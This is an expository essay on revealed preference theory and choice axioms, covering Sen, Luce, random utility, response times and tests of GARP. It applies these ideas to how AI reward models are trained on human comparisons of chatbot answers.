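Sen argued in 1973 that people find the axioms convincing because they imagine a person with preferences, not because anyone has confirmed the axioms by observation. In *Internal Consistency of Choice* (1993), he gave examples of sensible people who violate even alpha.

In one of Sen's examples, a dinner guest sees a single apple left in the fruit basket. The guest would like it but takes nothing, because it's rude to take the last one. If there had been two apples, the guest would have taken this one. Choosing the apple from the larger menu but refusing it from the smaller one violates alpha, even though the guest isn't confused.

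In another example, someone accepts an invitation to tea at the home of a distant acquaintance. If the acquaintance had offered a choice of tea or cocaine, the person would have stayed at home. The extra option gives the person information about the acquaintance, which Sen called the epistemic value of a menu. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa had described a similar case in 1957. A diner who can have steak or fish orders fish. On hearing that the kitchen also has snails and frog's legs, the diner switches to steak, reasoning that only a good restaurant would serve those dishes and that it can therefore be trusted with steak.

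The same thing could happen with the job application letter. Given only S and F, the user chooses F, the praise. If T is also offered, the user sees its list of nine faults and stops believing the praise. They don't have time to fix nine things, so they choose S, the one-line answer. An automatic check would flag a violation of alpha, though the user switched because they learned something from the menu.

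Bhattacharyya and colleagues distinguish cases like the steak from cases like the apple. The diner wants good steak throughout, and the longer menu only changes what the diner knows about the kitchen. The guest learns nothing from a second apple but wants to avoid taking the last one, a preference we can't state without mentioning the rest of the menu. An AI company could deal with cases like the steak by giving users the relevant information first, for instance by telling them about the nine faults before showing any answers, but norms like the guest's would still produce violations.

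Sen concluded that we can't determine whether choices are consistent without referring to something outside them, such as the person's objectives, values or norms.

### Describing the options differently

Defenders of the axioms can reply that Sen described the options too coarsely. Taking the last apple is a different act from taking one of two. If we list these acts as separate options, the guest prefers taking one of two apples to taking nothing, and taking nothing to taking the last apple, which is a consistent ranking.

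Bossert and Suzumura (2008), in *External Norms and Rationality of Choice*, do the same for the tea example. The invited person prefers tea in a drug-free home to staying in, and staying in to tea in a home with cocaine. A plain invitation to tea could lead to either kind of home, and the person may think the chance worth taking. Once the acquaintance mentions cocaine, only the worse kind is possible, so the person stays in.

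Bossert and Suzumura handle the apple example by keeping the options as they are and adding a list of prohibitions. Each entry names a menu and an option that a norm forbids choosing from it, such as the apple when there is only one. The person's choice must then be at least as good as everything the norm allows, but it need not be as good as what the norm forbids. Leaving the last apple is therefore no evidence that the guest would rather have nothing, and the guest's choices at both dinners are consistent with simply liking apples.

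Both methods can explain away any inconsistency if the analyst uses them freely. Suppose we write the whole menu into the description of each option, so that "F when T was available" and "F when T wasn't available" are different options. No option now appears on two different menus, so alpha never applies. Any choices will pass unless the user chooses differently from the same menu, and we could excuse that too by adding the date to each description. Prohibitions can also excuse any choice, because we can always suppose a norm against choosing whatever the user didn't choose.

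If F is a new option every time the menu changes, a user's choice of F from {S, F, T} no longer helps predict what they would take from {S, F}. A system that learns from users must be able to apply what it learns from one menu to the next.

So the reply needs a rule for when two descriptions count as different options. Bhattacharyya and colleagues treat them as different only when a specific criterion distinguishes them, such as a norm against taking the last fruit of its kind. The philosopher Johanna Thoma, whose work Beck discusses in *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory* (2024), proposes two conditions. The description should fit what the chooser believes about the options and include any feature the chooser notices that affects what they choose. Taken literally, the second condition is too permissive, since it would excuse any reversal between two menus that the chooser can tell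 apart.

Another reply is that alpha and beta apply only when changing the menu gives the chooser no new information about the options. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Preferences* questions whether anyone can identify those cases without relying on criteria of the same type as alpha and beta.

The best safeguard is probably to settle how the options are described before looking at the choices, using other evidence, such as asking the guest why they left the apple. But this accepts Sen's main point, as Bhattacharyya and colleagues do. The axioms can still test a record of choices, but only after someone has found out what the chooser took the options to be.

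### Choosing the wrong answer because it looks right

The American philosopher Daniel Hausman raised a related objection, that a choice reflects what someone believes as well as what they want. In *Revealed preference, belief, and game theory* (2000), he argued that the concept of revealed preference is unclear and that economists should abandon it. Beck gives the example of Sam, who eats a whole spoonful of wasabi thinking it's avocado cream. Anyone who infers that Sam likes wasabi by the spoonful will probably be wrong about what Sam eats next.

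Chatbot users can make the same kind of mistake. Suppose someone asks how to wash a wool jumper and gets two answers. One is a plain sentence recommending cool water. The other is a neat, numbered guide recommending a boil wash, which would ruin the jumper. The user knows nothing about wool and picks the guide.

Let p be the probability, in the user's opinion, that the guide is right, and q the probability that the plain sentence is right. Let v be how much better a right answer is for this user than a wrong one. If nothing else matters to them, they pick the guide when

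(p − q)·v > 0.

The user's pick shows only that this product is positive. If they want good advice and trust the guide more, with p = 0.7, q = 0.3 and v = 1, the product is 0.4. If they want to ruin the jumper and trust the guide less, with p = 0.3, q = 0.7 and v = −1, the product is also 0.4. The second explanation is absurd, but we know that from general knowledge about people and jumpers, not from the click. The user might also not care about accuracy at all and have picked the guide because they like numbered steps.

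A user who always picks the neatest option is as consistent as one who always picks by list order, so we can't tell which explanation is right by collecting more such choices.

How the system describes the choice affects what it does next. If it records that the user preferred a boil wash to a cool one, training will favour boil washes. If it instead follows Thoma's first condition and records that the user picked the answer that seemed more likely to be right, the same click is a reason to recommend cool water next time.

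But the log doesn't contain the user's beliefs. Beck reports the philosopher Francesco Guala's objection that putting beliefs into the description brings back the psychology that revealed preference theory was meant to avoid. The analyst also can't infer the beliefs from behaviour without already knowing the preferences. We can infer from the click that the user trusted the guide more if we assume they wanted a wearable jumper, or that they wanted good advice if we assume they trusted the guide more, but the click doesn't establish either assumption.

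The system could tell the user that boiling ruins wool and offer the two answers again. A user who switches probably wanted good advice all along. One who sticks with the guide may care more about the numbered steps, or may not believe the correction.

Beck notes that economists who model shopping usually leave beliefs out by assuming that shoppers know everything relevant about what they buy. That is a reasonable approximation for someone buying the coffee they have drunk for years. But people often ask a chatbot about things they don't know, which makes it hard for them to judge which answer is right.

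## Noisy choices: what choice frequencies can and cannot identify, from 1959

A user sees the answers S and T to the same question on two evenings, and picks S on one and T on the other. Unless the user is indifferent between them, this violates WARP. Strzalecki reports in *Stochastic Choice Theory* that people reverse a substantial fraction of their choices when offered the same options again, whether minutes or days later.

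Psychologists and statisticians studied how often people choose each option. These frequencies distinguish a user who takes T nine times out of ten from one who takes it five times out of ten. An analyst who treated every reversal as a tie would count both users as equally indifferent.

### Luce's axiom and the logit choice rule

In 1927, the American psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed that each option produces a feeling whose strength varies from one occasion to the next along a bell curve, and that people pick whichever option produces the stronger feeling at the time. In 1952, the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry proposed a simpler model for comparing two items. They gave each item a positive number, its strength, and assumed that its probability of winning equals its share of the combined strength. An item of strength 3 therefore beats one of strength 1 three times out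 of four.

Duncan Luce, who had come up with the steak and snails example two years earlier, showed in 1959 that a single axiom produces such strengths for menus of any size. Let p(x, A) be the probability that a person takes x from menu A, and assume it is never zero. Luce's axiom is that the odds between two options don't depend on what else is on offer:

p(x, A) / p(y, A) = p(x, B) / p(y, B) for any menus A and B that contain both x and y.

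Economists call this the independence of irrelevant alternatives, or the independence axiom for short.

To derive the strengths, we pick a reference option, say S, and record the odds of the user choosing each other option over it. If the user takes T over S three times out of four, the odds are 3. If they take F over S one time out of three, the odds are ½. By the axiom, these odds stay the same when all three answers are on the menu, so the probabilities of S, F and T are in the ratio 1 : ½ : 3. Since they add up to 1, they are 22%, 11% and 67%. The axiom also applies to menus without S. T is six times as likely as F on the full menu, so it is also six times as likely on {F, T}, where the user takes it 86% of the time.

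If w(x) is the odds of x against the reference option, the probability of x on any menu is w(x) divided by the sum of w over the menu. Writing v(x) for the natural logarithm of w(x) turns this into the logit choice rule:

p(x, A) = exp(v(x)) / Σ exp(v(y)), where the sum runs over every option y on A.

The rule also implies the axiom, because it makes the odds of choosing x over y equal to exp(v(x) − v(y)) on every menu. For menus of two, the rule is Bradley and Terry's model. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, describe this model as a standard assumption behind training AI models on people's comparisons.

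Votes between two answers can't test the axiom directly, because each pair appears in only one menu. But the axiom still requires that the odds of T over S, multiplied by the odds of S over F, equal the odds of T over F. In the example, 3 × 2 = 6. Luce and Patrick Suppes published this product rule in 1965. *A Characterization of the Luce Choice Rule for an Arbitrary Collection* points out that Luce's original result needs data from every possible menu, that the product rule needs data from every pair, and that most experiments and surveys have neither.

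### Value gaps and the noise scale

If u(x) is the value of option x to someone, we can write v(x) = β·u(x), where β measures how reliably the person acts on differences in value. At β = 0 they choose at random, and when β is large they choose the best option almost every time. The odds of choosing x over y depend only on β·(u(x) − u(y)). So if the person chooses T over S three times out of four, this product is ln 3, or about 1.1. The gap in value could be 1.1 with β = 1, or 11 with β = 0.1. The odds would also be the same if we added 100 to the value of every answer.

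That is still more than a perfectly consistent user would reveal, because noiseless choices couldn't show whether a company should replace a model that always gives S with an even mixture of T and F. Choice frequencies can show this under the logit rule, because people waver more when the gap in value is small. T is ahead of S by 1.1/β and S is ahead of F by ln 2/β, or about 0.7/β, so the mixture is better than S on average, whatever β is. But the calculation assumes that the values that explain the user's wavering are also the ones the company should average.

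Comparisons between people are harder. A user who picks one answer over another 3 to 1 might have a strong preference but read carelessly, or have only a weak preference and read closely. β can also change for the same person. Lindner and El-Assady (2022), in *Humans are not Boltzmann Distributions*, criticise AI researchers for using fixed models of human feedback when people's energy and motivation vary over time.

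Votes on answers to one prompt also don't show how valuable those answers are compared with answers to another prompt. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) illustrates this with an owner who can keep or replace an engine. At low mileage, keeping it is worth 1 and replacing it −0.5. At high mileage, the values are 0.2 and −0.5. A common method for recovering rewards from preferences gives 0.24 and −1.26 at low mileage, and 0.30 and −0.40 at high mileage. The differences between keeping and replacing are correct, at 1.5 for low mileage and 0.7 for high. But the recovered values make keeping the engine look slightly better at high mileage than at low, when it is much worse.

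### Two buses and two paraphrases

In a 1960 review of Luce's book, the economist Gérard Debreu objected to the independence axiom. His example involved recordings of Debussy and Beethoven, but the usual version is about transport. A commuter takes the train half the time when the alternative is a red bus. The company then adds a blue bus that is identical except for its colour. The commuter doesn't care about colour, so in a choice between any two of the three options, the odds are 1 to 1. The logit rule therefore gives each option a third when all three are available, and the train's share falls from 50% to 33%. A sensible prediction is that the train keeps its 50% and the buses get 25% each. But the odds of the train against the red bus would then rise from 1 to 1 to 2 to 1, which violates the axiom.

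Two paraphrases of one answer split its share of choices, as two buses split their riders. *RLHF and IIA* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2023) considers a case where 60% of people want one kind of message and 40% want another. If a menu has two versions of the popular message and one of the other, each popular version gets 30% of the choices and the other message gets 40%. Fitting the logit rule to these shares puts the less popular message ahead of each popular version by ln(4/3), or about 0.29. If we drop one of the paraphrases, the shares are 60% and 40%, and the order is correct.

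Xu and colleagues got the same result from a trained model. They had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and the more informative GPT-4 answer one question, whether Oppenheimer won a Nobel Prize. GPT-4 also simulated the voters, who picked a GPT-4 answer about 70% of the time. A reward model trained on menus with one answer from each source predicted about 70% of the voters' choices between new pairs. When the training menus had one GPT-3.5 answer and three GPT-4 answers, accuracy fell below 50%. The three GPT-4 answers split the 70%, so each got about 23%, less than the 30% for the single GPT-3.5 answer. The experiment covers only one question and simulated voters, but the arithmetic would be the same with real voters.

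Showing only pairs avoids this kind of vote splitting, but near-duplicates can still change which answer ranks first when users disagree. If a system shows every pair equally often, the Bradley–Terry model ranks answers by their average share of the vote against all the others. Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026), in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, identify this with the Borda rule, an eighteenth-century voting method. Suppose that, of 100 users, 35 rank the answers S, F, T; 25 rank them S, T, F; and 40 rank them F, T, S. S wins 60% of the vote against each rival. F wins 40% against S and 75% against T, an average of 57.5%, so S comes first. Adding a paraphrase of T that users like exactly as much leaves S's average at 60% but raises F's to 63%, so F comes first even though most users prefer S to F.

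*Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025) notes that merging the data for exact duplicates would be easy, but that a language model rarely writes the same answer twice and is more likely to swap an adjective for a synonym. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) describes a remedy that weights the votes so that a cluster of near-duplicates counts for about as much as one answer. This works if small changes in wording change people's votes only slightly.

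### Random utility

The random utility model is more general and can account for the bus example. On each occasion, a person's ranking of the options is drawn anew from a fixed probability distribution, and the person chooses the highest-ranked option available. The commuter could rank the train first on half of all days, the red bus first and the train last on a quarter, and the blue bus first and the train last on the remaining quarter. The same mathematics describes a population in which each person has one permanent ranking.

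The logit rule is a special case. We get it by adding an independent random amount to each option's value, drawn from a lopsided bell curve called the Gumbel distribution, and choosing the option with the highest total. The rule goes wrong on the buses because it assumes the random amounts are independent, when whatever makes the commuter want a red bus this morning should make them want a blue one too.

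Random utility is flexible, but some choice frequencies can't come from it. In 1960, Jacob Marschak and H. D. Block found conditions that every random utility model satisfies. For each option x and menu A,

Σ (−1)^(|B| − |A|) · p(x, B) ≥ 0,

where the sum runs over A and every larger menu B that contains it, and |B| is the number of options on B. The sum equals the probability that x ranks above everything else on A and below everything that isn't on A. A probability can't be negative, so neither can the sum. In 1978, Jean-Claude Falmagne proved the converse, that if all these sums are at least zero, some random utility model produces the frequencies.

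With three answers, random utility limits how often S can be chosen in two ways. First, adding an answer to the menu can't make S more popular, which is property alpha restated for probabilities. Second, the probability that S loses on the full menu can't exceed the sum of its probabilities of losing to F and to T in pairs. If S beats F 70% of the time and T 70% of the time, it must win between 40% and 70% of the time on the full menu. The logit rule predicts a single value, about 54%. The diner who switches to steak on hearing about the snails breaks the first limit, so random utility doesn't answer Sen's objections.

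Daniel McFadden and Marcel Richter developed another test that works for any collection of menus. It adds up the probabilities of any list of choices, with repeats allowed. The total can't exceed the largest number of those choices that a single ranking could produce. *Revealed Stochastic Preference* (2018) reports that other economists have complained that restrictions like this are "difficult to interpret", but the test is simple for a cycle of three pairs. A ranking can agree with at most two of the three choices, so their vote shares can't add up to more than 2. The earlier cycle among three users, with its two-thirds majorities, reached that limit exactly. If each majority were 70%, some users would have to be inconsistent.

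Choice frequencies can pass these tests without identifying users' rankings. Suppose half the users in one crowd rank four answers A, B, C, D and the other half rank them B, A, D, C. In a second crowd, half rank them A, B, D, C and half B, A, C, D. Both crowds produce the same vote shares on every possible menu. But users who prefer A to B also prefer C to D in the first crowd, and D to C in the second. A company that keeps only vote totals can't tell which crowd it has, so it can't use a user's vote between A and B to decide whether to show that user C or D.

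### A majority for the worse answer

Vote shares also don't measure how much better the chosen answer is. Suppose a user is in a hurry on 60% of occasions, when S is better than T by 1. On the other 40%, the user needs the detail, and S is worse by 3. If the user always picks the better answer, S wins 60% of the votes, so the logit rule puts it ahead by ln 1.5, or about 0.4. But its average advantage is 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, so if the company has to give one answer on every occasion, it should give T. Collecting more votes would not correct the logit rule's ranking, because S would still win about 60% of them.

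In *Time Will Tell* (2018, published in the *Journal of Political Economy* in 2021), Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer state the general result: unless we restrict the shape of the noise, choice frequencies reveal no preference between any two options. They say specialists have long known this. If S wins some of the time but not always, we can make its average value higher or lower than T's by supposing that one option's wins, even if rare, are large enough to outweigh the other's.

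If the noise is symmetric, meaning equally likely to push the gap up or down by any given amount, the option that wins more often also has the higher average value. The logit rule assumes symmetry for every pair, and S comes out ahead because of this assumption rather than because of the votes.

Symmetry can fail in ordinary situations. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues describe a choice between 1 for certain and a 5% chance of 20, made by a person whose attitude to risk varies evenly from quite cautious to quite adventurous. The person takes the certain 1 on 60% of occasions, but the gamble's average utility is about 0.05 higher, because they like it a lot when adventurous and dislike it only moderately when cautious.

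In both examples the votes come from one person. If they come from 100 different people, calculating an average of −0.6 also assumes that a loss of 3 to one person is three times as large as a gain of 1 to another, and many economists doubt that such comparisons mean anything. For those who accept them, Echenique and colleagues cite a bound by Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang on the ratio of the best option's average value to that of the option picked using only votes. In the worst case this ratio grows roughly as β/2, so at β = 10 the best option is worth about five times as much on average, even with unlimited votes.

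### What response times add

Psychologists have found that people decide faster when the gap between two options is wider, both when judging which of two numbers is larger and when picking their favourite colours. So the time someone takes contains information about the size of the gap that their vote does not.

Alós-Ferrer and colleagues turned this into a theorem. Their only important assumption about timing is that a larger gap on a given occasion means a faster choice. If, at every time t, at least as many people have chosen x within t seconds as have chosen y, then x has at least as high an average value as y, whatever the shape of the noise. In symbols, with F_x(t) for the fraction of x's wins that took at most t seconds, the condition is

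p(x)·F_x(t) ≥ p(y)·F_y(t) for all t.

The proof starts from the choices people make within t seconds, which are those where the gap was above some size. Varying t covers every size, so the condition means that, for any size of gap, x wins by that much or more at least as often as y does. Adding up these differences in frequency over all sizes gives x's average advantage, which therefore can't be negative.

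In the example with the hurried user, suppose a choice with a gap of 3 takes about three seconds and one with a gap of 1 takes about nine. After five seconds, T has 40 votes and S has none, but S leads once all the votes are counted. Neither leads throughout, so the theorem doesn't rank either above the other. This avoids the wrong ranking but doesn't provide the right one. If the noise is symmetric, however, the test always gives the correct ranking, so an analyst who believes in the logit rule loses nothing by using it.

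Response times can also replace assumptions about the exact shape of the noise. If the shape is symmetric and the same for every pair, Alós-Ferrer and colleagues can use response times to predict votes between answers that nobody has compared. For example, suppose y beats z 62.5% of the time and x beats z 80%. Their formula first finds the time by which 1/(2 × 0.625), or 80%, of y's wins over z had happened. If that time is six seconds, and 88% of x's wins over z came within six seconds, x should beat y 0.8 × 0.88, or about 70%, of the time. The logit rule gives 71% from the vote shares alone, but only because it assumes a particular shape for the noise.

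AI researchers have mostly used a more specific theory from psychology, the drift-diffusion model. In it, a person collects noisy evidence about which option is better, and the running total drifts towards the better one at a rate v, the difference in value. They choose x if the total reaches b first and the other option if it reaches −b first, so a higher b means a more cautious person. The probability of choosing x is 1/(1 + exp(−2bv)), which is the Bradley–Terry model with 2b setting how noisy the choices are.

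Votes alone identify only the product of b and v, but average decision time depends on them differently, so using both separates caution from the value gap. If two users both choose T over S 75% of the time and one takes four times as long on average, then under the model the slower user is twice as cautious and sees half the difference in value. This still assumes that both users' evidence is equally noisy from second to second.

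*Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024) applied this idea to systems that choose which comparisons to ask people about. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) used it to estimate reward functions, and *ResponseRank* (2025) treats quick votes as a sign of strong preferences. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) proves that a model given only a new user's votes can't always adapt to that user's tastes, and that adding response times removes this limitation.

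Echenique and colleagues study anonymous voters who disagree and may each vote only once. Their method weights each vote according to how long it took, with very fast votes counting for much more than slow ones. If the drift-diffusion model holds and everyone is equally cautious, the weighted average converges on the true average difference in value, however much people's tastes vary. They estimate caution from the fastest responses.

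The researchers tested the method on 13,793 choices by 98 people between a smaller reward today and a larger one later. They pooled the choices without identifying who made them, then compared the results with the average of separate estimates for each person. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match in direction, choices alone levelled off at about 0.993, and choices with response times reached 0.998. The improvement is consistent with the theory, but choices alone were already very close. The separate estimates came from the Bradley–Terry model, so the comparison doesn't test the method against what people really wanted.

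Choosing between two sums of money takes a few seconds, mostly spent deciding, while comparing two long chatbot answers takes much longer, mostly spent reading. The theorem of Alós-Ferrer and colleagues allows for extra delays that are unrelated to preference. But a user who skims may well favour the shorter answer or the one with headings, so reading time and preference are probably related. A very fast vote may also come from someone who read neither answer. RSI Arena discarded very fast votes for this reason, whereas Echenique and colleagues' method would give them the most weight.

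The standard datasets of votes on chatbot answers don't yet include response times, as Echenique and colleagues acknowledge, though they would be very easy to record. But response times wouldn't correct systematic mistakes. A user who is sure that wool needs a boil wash will choose the wrong guide quickly, and a method based on speed will count that as a strong preference.

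## Testing whether people satisfy the axioms, from 1969

While economists were still working out the theory, psychologists began testing whether people's choices satisfy its axioms. They designed small sets of options to provoke violations. Economists later measured consistency in whole populations, and a few AI researchers have started to check how consistent the people whose ratings train chatbots are.

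### Cycles among gambles

In 1969, the Israeli psychologist Amos Tversky set out to produce a cycle, using five gambles.

| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize | Average payout |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 7/24 | $5.00 | $1.46 |
| b | 8/24 | $4.75 | $1.58 |
| c | 9/24 | $4.50 | $1.69 |
| d | 10/24 | $4.25 | $1.77 |
| e | 11/24 | $4.00 | $1.83 |

Tversky showed each chance of winning as the shaded part of a circle, without numbers, so neighbouring gambles looked about equally likely to win. He expected people comparing neighbours to choose the bigger prize, which puts a above b, b above c, and so on down to e. The difference in chances between a and e is easy to see, so he expected people to pick e over a, which would complete the cycle.

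Amos Tversky tried the gambles on 18 students, kept the eight who seemed most prone to cycles, and showed each of them every pair 20 times over five weeks. Most of the eight showed the predicted pattern in their majority choices. But in 1985, Geoffrey Iverson and Jean-Claude Falmagne ran a more careful statistical test on the same data and found clear evidence of a cycle in only one of the eight.

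Michel Regenwetter, Jason Dana and Clintin Davis-Stober raised a more basic objection in 2011. A cycle in someone's majority choices doesn't show that they ever had cyclic preferences, because their ranking could have changed from one occasion to the next. Suppose a student is equally likely to hold any of five rankings: abcde, bcdea, cdeab, deabc or eabcd. Each link in Tversky's cycle (a above b, b above c, c above d, d above e and e above a) holds in four of the five, so the student's choices would match each link 80% of the time, even though their ranking is transitive on every occasion.

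Regenwetter and his co-authors reanalyzed data from more than 20 studies of people and animals, and found that many fitted a mixture of transitive rankings. This result is informative because, with five gambles, only about 5% of all possible sets of choice frequencies fit such a mixture. But a good fit only shows that varying preferences could explain the data. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) gives the same explanation for cycles in the choices of AI models.

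For a system that learns from users, varying rankings are hardly easier to handle than cycles, because the system would have to identify which ranking the user holds at the moment.

### Reversals, decoys and defaults

In 1971, the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic reported that people often choose one of two bets but put a higher price on the other. The economists David Grether and Charles Plott doubted this and ran their own experiments in 1979, hoping to eliminate the effect.

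In one pair of bets, the safe bet gives 35 chances in 36 of winning $4 and one of losing $1. The long shot gives 11 chances in 36 of winning $16 and 25 of losing $1.50. Both pay about $3.85 on average. Participants chose between the bets in each pair and named the lowest price at which they would sell each one. When the bets were hypothetical, participants who chose the safe bet put a higher price on the long shot about 56% of the time. With real money at stake, they did so about 70% of the time.

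If prices reveal preferences in the same way as choices, this is a cycle. Someone who would sell the safe bet for $4 and the long shot for $6 prefers the long shot to $5, and $5 to the safe bet, but chose the safe bet over the long shot. But pricing and choosing may not measure the same thing. Tversky, Slovic and Daniel Kahneman tested this in 1990 and attributed only about a tenth of reversals to intransitive preferences. About two thirds came from people putting too high a price on the long shot. So asking users to score answers out of 100 may rank the answers differently from asking them to vote.

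Joel Huber, John Payne and Christopher Puto tested a form of property alpha in 1982. If one restaurant has better food and another is closer, the property implies that adding a third, with worse food than the first and further away than it, should not increase the share of customers who choose the first. They gave 153 students choices like this in six categories, including cars, beers and restaurants. Adding the inferior option, called a decoy, raised the share of the option it resembled by about nine percentage points on average, although almost nobody chose the decoy. Random utility models, including the logit rule, don't allow a new option to raise the share of an existing one.

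The decoy effect seems to depend on how the options are presented. The original experiments described them with a few numbers, which makes it obvious that one is worse than another. Two teams repeated the experiment many times in 2014, often with pictures or real products, and mostly failed to find the effect. Chatbot answers are long texts, so there is less reason to expect the effect with them.

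Pension defaults are the best-known case from outside the laboratory. In 1998, a large American company began enrolling new employees in its pension plan automatically, at 3% of pay, unless they opted out. Before that, employees had to sign up, but they had the same options. Brigitte Madrian and Dennis Shea reported in 2001 that 86% of the employees hired under the new system were in the plan, compared with 49% of those hired the year before, even though the earlier group had had more time to join. About 60% of the new participants kept both the default contribution and the default fund, a combination that hardly anyone had chosen before the change.

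If the two groups were alike, at least 37% of employees would join under one default and stay out under the other. That violates WARP, unless we count joining by filling in a form as a different option from joining by doing nothing. The figures don't show which of the two choices these employees wanted.

### How large is a violation?

People often fail the GARP test. *GARP-EFM* (2026) reports that only 20 of 154 people in one experiment satisfied GARP across all 50 of their choices. A shopper who wastes a penny and one who wastes half their budget both fail the test, so economists have devised several measures of how bad a violation is.

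The most common measure of how closely a shopper's purchases satisfy GARP is the critical cost efficiency index (CCEI), which Afriat proposed in 1972. Under GARP, every bundle the shopper could have afforded counts as rejected. To compute the CCEI, researchers count a bundle as rejected only if it would have cost at most a fraction e of what the shopper spent. The CCEI is the largest e at which a utility function fits the purchases. A score of 1 means that the purchases satisfy GARP.

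The coffee and tea shopper bought (2,1) at prices (2,1) and (1,2) at prices (1,2). They spent 5 each day, and the bundle they rejected would have cost 4, or 80% of that. If e is above 0.8, the reduced budget would buy the rejected bundle with money left over, so each bundle is still revealed preferred to the other and the contradiction remains. At 0.8, the rejected bundle costs exactly as much as the reduced budget, so a shopper indifferent between the two could have made these purchases. The CCEI is therefore 0.8. The shopper may have spent 5 each day when a bundle they liked just as much would have cost 4.

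Federico Echenique, SangMok Lee and Matthew Shum proposed the money pump index in 2011 to measure how much a trader could earn from the shopper's inconsistency. The trader buys (1,2) for 4 at Monday's prices and sells it to the shopper for 5 at Tuesday's. The trader also buys (2,1) for 4 at Tuesday's prices and sells it to the shopper for 5 at Monday's. The trader makes 2 on sales of 10, so the index is 20%.

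The two measures can disagree. Suppose Monday's bundle would have cost 4.95 on Tuesday instead of 4. The CCEI rises to 0.99, because ignoring the weaker link is enough to break the cycle. The money pump index depends on both links, so it falls only to 10.5%.

Chen and colleagues describe two more indices. The Houtman–Maks index is the largest share of purchases that are consistent with each other, which is 50% here because either purchase is consistent on its own. The minimum cost index is the lowest cost of removing the contradiction by ignoring revealed preferences, as a share of total spending. Ignoring one of them here costs 1 out of 10, so the index is 10%. In practice, the choice of index matters little, since the rank correlations between the four averaged about 0.8 among the shoppers in this study.

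### How often random choices would pass

A high score means little if almost anyone would get one. Economists usually check a test's power to rule this out, by simulating shoppers who choose at random and seeing how they score.

To calculate the test's power for the two days of coffee and tea, suppose a shopper divides each day's 5 between the drinks at random, with every split equally likely. The purchases contradict each other only if the shopper spends more than two thirds of the money on coffee on Monday, when it is the expensive drink, and more than two thirds on tea on Tuesday. Each happens a third of the time, so both happen one time in nine. The random shopper therefore passes 89% of the time, so passing on these two receipts is almost no evidence of stable preferences.

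More purchases make the test harder to pass, but more goods make it easier, as Crawford and Tian proved. They also measured how quickly adding goods makes it easier, using simulated budgets with as much price variation as in nearly a million real grocery transactions from Denver. With ten purchases, random shoppers pass more than 90% of the time once there are nine goods. With twenty purchases, it takes only 13 goods. A supermarket sells thousands of goods, but with just 20, 95% of random shoppers pass even when there are 50 purchases.

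One remedy is to sort the goods into groups and assume that people choose within each group independently of the rest. With 24 goods and ten purchases, almost every shopper who chooses at random passes the test without groups. If the goods are split into six groups of four and purchases must satisfy GARP within each group as well as overall, about 7% pass. But a real shopper could then fail because the groups were wrong, for example if they buy less pasta when they buy more potatoes and the two are in different groups.

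Experimenters avoid most of this problem by offering only two goods and choosing budgets that cross often.

### Households and supermarkets

In 2014, Syngjoo Choi, Shachar Kariv, Wieland Müller and Dan Silverman published the best-known large test of this kind, on 1,182 members of a Dutch household panel. Each participant divided money between two accounts 25 times, knowing that only one account would pay out and that each was equally likely to be chosen. The exchange rate between the accounts changed every round. The average CCEI was 0.881. People whose score was one standard deviation higher belonged to households with 15% to 19% more wealth, after the researchers adjusted for income, education and similar factors. The researchers concluded that the score captures a general ability to make good decisions.

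Echenique, Lee and Shum applied their index to two years of supermarket food purchases by 494 American households. About four in five violated GARP, but the money pump was small, at around 6% of spending, and they could not rule out that measurement error explained the violations. Chen and colleagues give the average CCEI in these data as 0.976. Supermarket prices change little from month to month, so the budgets rarely cross, and a careless shopper has few chances to contradict themselves. The better scores therefore don't show that American shoppers are more consistent than Dutch households.

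Chen and colleagues tested the same people in both settings. They scored two years of monthly meat and vegetable purchases by 1,055 regular customers of a Chinese supermarket chain, and also had each customer divide money between two risky accounts 22 times. The average scores were almost identical, at 0.946 in the supermarket and 0.941 in the experiment. Both tests had reasonable power, since simulated random choices scored above 0.9 only 6% of the time in the supermarket test and under 2% of the time in the experiment.

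But customers' scores in the two settings were almost uncorrelated on all four indices. In a second experiment, 302 other customers divided money between risky accounts, between themselves and a stranger, and between ham and tomatoes. The correlations between these tasks ranged from about 0.25 to 0.41, so consistency carries over to some extent when the tasks look alike. Consistency in supermarket purchases barely carried over from one pair of years to another, with correlations between 0.11 and 0.19.

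Measurement probably explains part of the difference, because the researchers had to construct the supermarket budgets but could set the experimental ones exactly. Supermarket purchases were also closer to random. By a test that reshuffles each person's choices, 77% of customers were clearly better than random in the experiment and only 23% in the supermarket. Some of the inconsistency may reflect changing tastes rather than error, since customers' tastes seemed to differ between spring and autumn, and between mealtimes and the rest of the day.

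I would expect the same of chatbot users.

A score from one kind of task, such as choosing between poems, probably wouldn't show how consistent the same user is when choosing between pieces of tax advice.

### People who rate AI answers

No one appears to have published a GARP-style test of people who use chatbots or rate their answers. Yet Rawat points out that the Bradley–Terry model, which many companies fit to people's votes, assumes even more than GARP does. Researchers have tested AI models this way. Andrews cites an experiment in which GPT-3.5 divided budgets between two goods and averaged a CCEI above 0.997, higher than people in similar experiments.

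The evidence on raters is more piecemeal. The most direct comes from *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), in which people compared two answers to questions they had previously asked ChatGPT. Three days later, ten of them judged 75 of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer 68% of the time. The rate was 74% for pairs where they had called one answer much better, and 59% where they had called it slightly better.

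Repeating a menu tests WARP. If the switches are pure noise, a rater who picks their favourite 80% of the time would agree with themselves 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). The true figure may be a little higher, because a change to "about the same" also counted as a failure to repeat. But the researchers had selected pairs with large differences, which should be easier to judge than most. The result is a rough guide because it comes from only ten people.

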